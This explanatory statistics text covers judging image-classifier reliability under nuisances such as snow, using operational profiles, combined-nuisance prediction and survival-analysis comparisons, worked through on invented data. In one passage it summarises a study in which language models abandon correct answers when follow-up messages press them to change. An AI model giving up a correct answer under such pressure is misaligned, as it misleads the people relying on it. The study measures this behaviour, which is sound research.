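Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide all possible inputs into small cells. If Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the failure rate within that cell, the overall probability of misclassification is

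λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

This is 1 − R if each cell is a severity level. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as a failure when it differs from the true label, not merely when it changes. Their example is a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input. It is perfectly robust because its answers never change, but it is unreliable.

In their worked example, Zhao and colleagues classify points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate how often each cell occurs from the density of the existing data, and its failure rate from random points inside it. If a cell contains no data, its true label is unknown, so they use the classifier's most common answer there as the label. An empty cell where the classifier is consistently wrong would then appear to have no failures. A photograph has far more dimensions than a point in a square, and they acknowledge that the method is hard to scale up. A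 severity scale avoids most of this difficulty, but only for the nuisance it measures.

The method also assumes that the existing data are a random sample of what the classifier will meet. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may be false, because developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of each kind of input. A test set with equal numbers of photographs at levels 0 to 5 is balanced in the same way, so its proportions don't measure how often each level occurs in real weather.

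For a snow camera, weather records or a few months of the camera's own pictures would be a better source. Someone then has to place the real snow on the test's severity scale, which is probably the hardest step. In CNS-Bench, for example, a classifier did worse on real photographs of snow than at any slider setting. A log from a mild winter would also be misleading. If one picture in a hundred moves from level 0 to level 5, R falls by 0.006 for A and 0.007 for B.

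Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method of Zhao and colleagues to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They found only two earlier studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine learning. They derive the requirement for a classifier from a safety target for the whole vehicle, using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that can cause an accident. One way to justify the target is to require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI.

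Aviation engineers similarly use a description of the conditions a model has to handle, called an *operational design domain*. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats the probability of each input as a key part of this description, and defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A fault tree from earlier work allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Because an average flight meets two signs, the target for the vision component is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent trials without a failure.

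The system gets 12 images of each sign. If one detection were enough and misses were independent, the detector could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target, since 0.49¹² is just under 2 × 10⁻⁴. But all 12 images show the same sign in the same weather. If snow that hid the sign in one image hid it in all 12, the detector could miss it in only 0.02% of images. An operating distribution for such a system should describe the conditions of each approach to a sign, not of each image.

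### Several nuisances at once

Snow often comes with poor light, and a model that works under each alone may fail when they occur together. Three nuisances at six levels each, including level 0, give 216 combinations to test, and four give 1,296.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reduces the work by testing one or two nuisances at a time and predicting accuracy under the remaining combinations. The simplest prediction assumes that the nuisances act independently and multiplies the accuracies. If accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate nuisances, the predicted accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The tester can check the independence assumption with a chi-square test that compares the products with measured results for pairs.

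The product needs an adjustment when a model makes errors on unaltered images. An object detector in the study scores 82.2% at level 0, where there is no nuisance. Two nuisances that had no effect would leave it at 82.2%, but the product would predict 67.6%. Dividing the product for a pair by the accuracy at level 0 removes this error. The product also assumes that failures under the two nuisances are independent, which is doubtful because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose model A is right on 65% of photographs in snow and 80% in blur. If every photograph that fails in blur also fails in snow, and the combination causes no new failures, the accuracy under both is 65%, not the predicted 52%. If the combination does cause new failures, the accuracy could be far lower.

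For nuisances that aren't independent, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the results for single nuisances and pairs. They checked its predictions against tests of all the combinations on four image tasks and one language task. For three nuisances, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy. That figure includes the single and paired tests used for training, so it somewhat overstates how well the method predicts new combinations. When all three nuisances were at level 3 or higher, a condition absent from the training data, the largest error in the average accuracy was 0.109.

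The method needed at least 58% fewer runs than testing every combination. Stopping each test once its result had settled raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks. An error of 0.1 is too large for a model that must meet a strict requirement, so a tester should test the most important combinations directly. Arif and colleagues found that adding some tests with three nuisances improved the predictions. They also warn that a combination can make an image unidentifiable, and that their automatic measure of image quality doesn't always detect this.

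The summary score is an unweighted average over the combinations of conditions. To estimate the probability of failure in use, the tester has to weight each combination by how often it occurs. Suppose a model is right on every clear daytime picture, 80% of pictures with only snow or only darkness, and 20% of pictures with both. Snow and darkness each affect a fifth of the pictures. If they occur independently, the model is right 90.4% of the time. If they always occur together, it is right only 84% of the time. Knowing how often snow and darkness each occur isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

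Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose a formula for how two kinds of stress combine:

g = g₀ − aσ − bρ − cσρ.

Here σ and ρ are the strengths of the two stresses, and g is the margin by which the system still meets its requirement. When c is positive, the two stresses together reduce the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, a model has an accuracy margin of 0.25 and loses 0.05 per level of snow and 0.05 per level of blur. With blur at level 2 and no interaction, the margin reaches zero at snow level 3. With c = 0.01, it reaches zero at about level 2.1.

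The formula is a conjecture. The evidence for it comes from Shakhovska and colleagues, who tested the interaction on two sets of online posts and one set of medical measurements, not on images. The stresses were too little training data and wrong labels in that data. The estimates of c were −0.03, −0.03 and 0.03, so the effects were nearly additive, and the researchers found no general law that combined stresses do extra harm.

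They treat c near zero as a sign that two stresses act independently, which conflicts with the product rule in TestifAI. If each nuisance alone leaves accuracies of 1 − aσ and 1 − bρ, multiplying them gives

1 − aσ − bρ + abσρ,

so c would be −ab, a negative number. The two definitions are close when both effects are small. When each nuisance alone lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.6, the additive formula with c = 0 predicts 0.20 for the pair, and the product predicts 0.36.

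## Comparing models when thresholds are missing or curves cross

In the invented example, model B has a higher restricted mean than model A, but A has more survivors at level 5. Their survival curves cross between levels 4 and 5, so a buyer's choice depends on how they will use the model.

| Summary | A | B | C | Use it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean up to level 5 | 3.85 | 4.43 | 5 | All severities from 0 to 5 are about equally common |
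| Share surviving level 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | The camera matters most in the heaviest snow |
| Level by which 10% have failed | (0, 1] | (2, 3] | above 5 | Early errors are costly |
| Model threshold for 75% accuracy | 3 | 4 | above 5 | Staff switch the camera off when accuracy is too low |

*Invented data. The restricted mean counts each failure at the level where the tester saw it.*

If the buyer knows how often each severity occurs, stress-strength reliability is a better guide than any of these. C has the highest curve at every tested severity, so on these photographs it is the best choice for any use within the tested range.

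According to *Crossing survival curves*, a review of statistical tests, curves generally cross because survival times vary more in one group than in the other. A's survival times vary more than B's because A fails early on many photographs and survives on many others, while most of B's failures come at levels 4 and 5.

### The chance that one model outlasts the other

Another way to compare the models is to draw one photograph at random for A and another, independently, for B, and see which model fails at the lower severity. To find the probability that B outlasts A, the tester multiplies the share of A's failures at each level by the share of photographs on which B survives that level:

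0.10 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.448.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| B outlasts A | 0.448 |
| A outlasts B | 0.347 |
| Both fail in the same interval | 0.085 |
| Both survive level 5 | 0.120 |

*Invented data: models A and B on independently drawn photographs.*

The last two outcomes are undecided and have a total probability of 0.205. B's true chance of outlasting A is therefore between 0.448 and 0.653, and A's is between 0.347 and 0.552, so either model could be ahead. *Probabilistic index models for hierarchical survival outcomes* (2026) distinguishes a genuine tie from a *censoring-induced* tie, where the data end too soon to show which failure came first. If both models survive level 5, the tie is censoring-induced, and heavier snow might separate them. Testing at extra levels between the existing ones would separate most pairs that fail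 in the same interval.

A common convention splits the undecided probability equally between the two sides. *Interpreting Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Survival and Longitudinal Outcomes* (2026) does this for pairs of patients who both outlive the study period. Here, it gives B a total of 0.448 + 0.1025, or about 0.55. The convention is reasonable for a buyer who doesn't care what happens beyond level 5, but it doesn't show that the models perform equally well there.

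Medical statisticians also use two summaries that avoid splitting the ties. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* describes the net benefit, the share of wins minus the share of losses, which here is 0.101 in B's favour. *Comparison of primary analysis strategies of randomized controlled trials with multiple endpoints* explains the win ratio, wins divided by losses, which here is 1.29. Only the net benefit works for C, which wins 60% of pairs against A and loses none. Its net benefit is 0.60, but the win ratio would require dividing by zero.

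With three or more models, pairwise results can form a cycle. Suppose D fails on every photograph at level 3. E fails on 60% of photographs at level 2 and survives on the rest, and F fails on 40% at level 1 and 60% at level 4. If a photograph is drawn independently for each model, D outlasts E in 60% of pairs, F outlasts D in 60%, and E outlasts F in 64%. *Survival of the Fittest Group* (2018) avoids such cycles by comparing each group with the average survival curve of all the groups. With ties split equally, the probability of outlasting a random draw from that average is 0.513 for E, 0.500 for D and 0.487 for F.

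### Gehan's and Efron's methods for undecided pairs

Gehan's test (1965) counts only pairs of observations in which one definitely lasted longer. *Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) describes how the test pools both groups and scores each observation by the difference between the number of others that definitely lasted longer and the number that definitely lasted less long. A photograph that survived level 5 definitely outlasted one that failed at level 5, and two survivors add nothing to each other's scores. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. For A and B, the p-value is about 0.20.

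Unfortunately, Gehan's result depends on how many photographs leave the test early. In the earlier invented example, 26 of A's photographs left before level 5. If B's record stays complete, the share of undecided pairs rises from 0.205 to 0.351. B definitely wins 0.391 of the pairs and A 0.258, so the win ratio rises from 1.29 to 1.52, although neither model has changed.

Efron's method estimates how those pairs would have ended. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* explains that it takes the missing probabilities from the two Kaplan-Meier curves. For example, A classified one photograph correctly up to level 2, where the photograph left the test, and B failed on another in (3, 4]. Gehan's method leaves this pair undecided. Using A's curve, Efron's method gives:

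- A outlasts B: S(4)/S(2) = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625
- B outlasts A: (0.80 − 0.65)/0.80 = 0.1875
- same interval: (0.65 − 0.50)/0.80 = 0.1875

This restores the original 0.448 and 0.347 over all the pairs. *An assessment of the benefit-risk balance of FOLFIRINOX in metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma* handled undecided pairs of cancer patients the same way. The method assumes, as Kaplan-Meier does, that photographs drop out for reasons unrelated to failure.

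The two models' survival curves can't show which photograph in a pair would fail first if both survive level 5, because neither curve continues past that level. Efron treated the largest observation as a failure, so such a pair counts as a tie.

### The log-rank test and crossing curves

The *log-rank test* is the most common test of whether two survival curves differ. At each level, it compares a model's failures with the number expected if both models had the same failure rate. *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data* describes the calculation. At level 1, for example, each model has 100 photographs at risk and the two have 12 failures between them, so A's expected number is 6.

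| Level | A at risk | B at risk | Failures, both models | A: expected | A: observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 6.0 | 10 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 98 | 13 | 6.2 | 10 | +3.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 95 | 25 | 11.4 | 15 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 85 | 35 | 15.2 | 15 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 45 | 19.6 | 10 | −9.6 |
| Total | | | 130 | 58.4 | 60 | +1.6 |

*Invented data: the log-rank calculation for models A and B.*

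A has 11 more failures than expected at levels 1 to 3 and 10 fewer at levels 4 and 5. These differences nearly cancel, so the p-value is 0.74. A tester who saw only the p-value would conclude that the models were about the same, although each is clearly better in one part of the range. If testing had ended at level 4, the p-value would have been 0.008.

The log-rank test works best when one group's failure rate is a constant multiple of the other's, which cannot be true if the curves cross. In the simulations of *Beyond Bonferroni*, it lost power drastically when the curves crossed, while four methods designed for crossing curves kept high power. Medical researchers often use it anyway. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 studies in five journals, in which 47% had crossing curves and 70% of those used the log-rank test. In *Which test for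 crossing survival curves?*, Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022) call it the gold standard but also warn that its power can be low.

One alternative uses the largest gap between the two curves. Another tests the shift levels below and above the crossing separately, but *Crossing survival curves* warns that choosing the dividing point is problematic. A tester who chooses it after seeing the curves is more likely to find a difference that is due to chance.

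### Using the same photographs for both models

The log-rank and Gehan tests assume two independent groups, such as patients who received different drugs. But A and B classified the same 100 photographs, and a photograph that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. A *paired* method compares the two results for each photograph, which removes much of the effect of varying difficulty from the comparison.

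McNemar's test compares two models on the same photographs at one severity level. It counts only the photographs that exactly one model gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each of these errors is equally likely to come from either model. The next table adds invented pairings to the original data without changing either model's totals.

| Level | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong | Exact p-value |
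|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 13 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 22 | 7 | 28 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 0.099 |

*Invented data: McNemar's test for models A and B on the same 100 photographs.*

B is convincingly better up to level 4, even if the tester divides the usual 5% significance cutoff by five to account for the five tests. A's lead at level 5 could be due to chance.

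The test also works for a model that never fails, such as C. At level 1, B alone misclassifies 2 photographs and C alone misclassifies none, which gives a p-value of 0.5 and no evidence of a difference. At level 3, the counts are 15 and 0, and the p-value is below 0.001. If neither model fails, there are no photographs that only one of them misclassifies, and the tester needs heavier snow or harder photographs to tell them apart.

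A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the restricted means. The tester draws 100 photographs with repeats allowed, keeps both models' failure points for each one, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the differences gives a standard error and a confidence interval. For the invented pairings, B's lead of 0.58 levels has a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.80. Redrawing the photographs separately for each model would raise the standard error to 0.17, so matching the paired test's precision would take more than twice as many photographs. If photographs of the same class tend to fail together, the tester should redraw whole classes, still keeping both models' results paired.

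In these pairings, B outlasts A on 41 photographs, A outlasts B on 24, both fail in the same interval on 15, and both survive on 20. *A nonparametric relative treatment effect for direct comparisons of censored paired survival* (2022) estimates the probability that one member of such a pair outlasts the other. With the 35 ties split equally, this probability is 0.585 for B, compared with 0.55 when photographs are drawn independently for each model. The first figure compares the two models on the same scene, which is usually the comparison a buyer wants.

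### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

At level 4, the accuracies of A and B differ significantly, with a p-value of 0.008 from McNemar's test and 0.03 even from an unpaired test. Their exact 95% intervals still overlap, at 0.398 to 0.602 for A and 0.548 to 0.743 for B, so overlap alone does not rule out a significant difference.

Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, because the errors of two independent estimates partly cancel. If each estimate has a standard error of e, their difference has a standard error of √2 × e, or about 1.41e. The difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41e, or about 2.77e. The intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96e, or 3.92e, a much stricter test that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. If the models are tested on the same photographs and their errors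 are positively correlated, the standard error of the difference is even smaller.

Confidence intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but overlap doesn't show that there is no difference, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* explains for health surveys. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that it does among common misreadings. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to a 5% test for independent samples. The one-sigma rule that Dünkel and colleagues used to rank classifiers finds differences too readily, since it corresponds to a significance level of about 16% for independent samples of equal precision.

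It is better to report an interval for the difference itself. At level 4, B's accuracy is 15 percentage points higher than A's, with an approximate paired interval of 5 to 25 points.

### Which photographs to compare

Models A, B and C classify every photograph correctly at level 0, but real models make some errors even there. Leaving out each model's own level-0 errors can reverse the ranking of two models.

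Suppose 60 of 100 photographs are easy and 40 are hard. At level 0, model G classifies all 100 correctly, while model H gets only the 60 easy ones right. At level 3, G still gets 51 easy and 18 hard photographs right, and H gets 45 easy ones right.

| Photographs included | G at level 3 | H at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model itself gets right at level 0 | 69/100 = 69% | 45/60 = 75% |
| Those both models get right at level 0 | 51/60 = 85% | 45/60 = 75% |
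| All photographs | 69/100 = 69% | 45/100 = 45% |

*Invented data: models G and H.*

H is ahead in the first row, although G does better on the easy photographs and is the only model to get any hard ones right. H benefits from failing on the hard photographs before the snow begins.

Comparing two models only on the photographs they both get right makes the comparison fair. Adding a weak third model leaves fewer photographs that every model gets right, which can change the result for the two stronger models. A tester can limit this effect by choosing the common photographs separately for each pair of models.

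Most buyers will want the result on all photographs, with errors at level 0 counted as failures at that level. A report can also give the results on common photographs and each model's accuracy at level 0, so that readers can tell whether a model is ahead because it tolerates snow or because it was more accurate to begin with.

### Regression with the model as a covariate

A regression can compare many models at once and adjust for other *covariates*, or explanatory variables, such as the class of the object. *Cox regression* works with the hazard, which on a grid of levels is the share of photographs still classified correctly that fail at the next level. It assumes

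h(s) = h₀(s) × exp(βx),

where h₀(s) is the hazard for a reference model. With A as the reference, x is 0 for A and 1 for B, and exp(β) is the *hazard ratio*, which has to be the same at every severity.

The ratio is far from constant here. A's hazards are 10%, 11%, 19%, 23% and 20%, and B's are 2%, 3%, 11%, 24% and 54%, so the ratio of B's hazard to A's rises from 0.2 at level 1 to 2.7 at level 5. A single estimate for the whole test is about 0.94. Like the log-rank test, it doesn't show the crossing, and it also ignores the pairing. If the tester treats each photograph as a separate group, Cox regression uses only which model failed first on each photograph, and the ratio becomes 24/41, or 0.59.

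An *accelerated failure time* (AFT) model instead assumes that one model's curve is a stretched version of the other's:

S_B(s) = S_A(s/φ).

If φ were 1.5, B would tolerate 1.5 times as much snow as A at every point on the curve. A constant ratio doesn't fit A and B either, because the severity by which 10% of photographs have failed is more than twice as high for B as for A, but the median is at most 1.67 times as high. The AFT model also requires severity numbers that can meaningfully be multiplied, whereas Cox regression uses only their order.

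### When one model never fails

The estimate of β has no finite value when C is in the regression, just as the Weibull curve for C alone had no best fit. Suppose C's hazard is r times A's. When the first failure occurs, each model has 100 photographs at risk, so the probability that the failure is A's is 100/(100 + 100r). This is 0.50 if r = 1, 0.91 if r = 0.1 and 0.99 if r = 0.01. All 60 failures are A's, so the likelihood keeps rising as r approaches zero and β falls towards minus infinity. Yoneoka and Saito (2015), in *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data*, call this a "monotone likelihood".

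The usual remedy is *Firth's correction*, which adds a penalty to the log-likelihood. *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships* applied it to a lung disease so rare that more than 99% of the records were censored, and gives the formula as

log L + 0.5 log |I|,

where I measures how much information the data contain about the estimate. As r approaches zero, so does I, and the penalty stops the estimate from running away. For C compared with A, the corrected hazard ratio is about 0.006, roughly what the tester would get by giving C half a failure. *The Over-Expression of E2F3 Might Serve as Prognostic Marker for Neuroblastoma Patients* used the correction for the same reason, because some groups of patients had no events.

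The correction also helps when there are only a few failures. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* found in simulations that the corrected model produced an estimate more often than the standard one, and that profile likelihood intervals were more reliable. *On estimation for accelerated failure time models with small or rare event* found that ordinary Weibull AFT fits exaggerated covariate effects, more so with heavier censoring, and that the correction reduced this bias.

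A finite estimate can still be almost uninformative. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality* used Firth's correction in a study of deaths among HIV patients and reported a hazard ratio of 7.6 for tuberculosis status, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1,041.

For C, an upper bound on r is more useful than the estimate. If r were about 0.04, there would be only a 5% chance that all 60 failures were A's, so r is below about 0.04 with 95% confidence. Under the Cox model, C's survival at level 5 would then be at least 0.40^0.04, or 0.96. The exact formula for 100 photographs without a failure gave a lower bound of 0.97 without assuming a constant hazard ratio. Regression is therefore worth using for C only if the tester needs to adjust for other covariates.

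### Two studies that used survival regression

Meyers and colleagues used these regressions to predict how long an attacker needs to make an image classifier fail. They tested ResNet classifiers of five depths on MNIST digits and on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with several attacks and defences. For each attack, they used 100 images, balanced by class, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. They included attack strength, meaning how much the attack changed the image, as a covariate, whereas in a snow test severity would be the outcome.

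One measure of fit was the *concordance index*, the share of comparable pairs that a regression puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out CIFAR-10 data, the Weibull and log-logistic AFT models scored 0.92 and the lognormal 0.91. Their predicted probabilities of failure differed much more in accuracy, with average errors of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.26 respectively.

Meyers and colleagues chose the Weibull model for its accurate probabilities. That choice seems right, but their AIC scores are hard to believe. The exponential model is a special case of the Weibull, so with the same data and covariates, its AIC can be at most 2 lower than the Weibull's, which is the penalty for the Weibull's extra parameter. The published exponential AIC is about 11,000 lower, so one of the fits probably failed or used different settings. The failure times are also approximate, because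 the researchers timed whole batches and divided by the number of images.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* comes closer to comparing models because it includes model identity as a covariate, with nine language models. Each model answered 700 questions in 39 subjects, and after each answer it received up to eight follow-up messages that pressed it to change that answer. The failure point was the first round with an inconsistent answer, and conversations that stayed consistent for all eight rounds were right-censored. The data covered 36,951 rounds.

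| Regression | Concordance index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Lognormal AFT | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

*Selected results from Time-To-Inconsistency. The Brier score measures errors in predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A random survival forest averages many decision trees.*

The study's checks rejected the assumption of a constant hazard ratio for sudden changes of topic (p = 0.032). In a larger Cox model, they also rejected it for differences in how language models responded to such changes (p = 0.003). The study concludes that AFT models suit this kind of failure better.

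The gap in Brier scores is too large for that explanation alone. A forecast of 50% for every conversation in every round would score 0.25, so the Cox model did worse than a forecast with no information. An error in calculating its predictions seems at least as likely as a poor assumption. The lognormal model's score of 0.000 in round 8 is also suspicious, because 52 of the 140 held-out conversations in another part of the study never failed. If the scoring left out conversations that never failed, a model could score zero in the last round by predicting that every conversation would fail.

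The number 140 is puzzling because the researchers held out a fifth of the conversations, and 36,951 rounds must come from more than 4,000 conversations, a fifth of which is more than 800. The researchers also kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, so the nine models were compared on different questions, as with G and H. The study's results are reasonable evidence that survival regression can be applied to AI failures, but weak evidence about which regression to use.

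### What the concordance index leaves out

Both studies show that models with similar concordance scores can predict very different probabilities. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers rely far too much on the concordance index. They reviewed 92 survival analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't match their stated aims, often without stating their assumptions about censoring.

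The index measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If a regression predicted that every photograph would fail at twice its true severity, the index would still be perfect, but the predicted model threshold would be twice the true one. To predict thresholds, a tester also needs to measure error in severity levels or in probabilities.

Censoring can also bias the index, because the pairs that can be compared may not represent all pairs. Lillelund and colleagues showed this in simulations where they knew the true failure times. As they strengthened the link between censoring and failure, the true index fell from 0.634 to 0.609 and the true Brier score worsened from 0.090 to 0.245. The same scores calculated from censored data became more biased and could even improve. A filter that removes hard photographs creates this kind of link between censoring and failure in an image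 test.

They recommend choosing the measure to fit the aim, stating the assumptions about censoring and, for new methods, reporting measures of ranking, error and calibration together. They also argue that bias can still matter when researchers compare two methods on the same data, because it may not affect both equally, particularly if only one allows for a link between censoring and failure.

In the invented data, 1,125 of model A's 4,950 pairs of photographs can't be compared, because both photographs survive or both fail in the same interval. Model C has no comparable pairs, so the concordance index can't be computed for a regression that predicts C's failure points.
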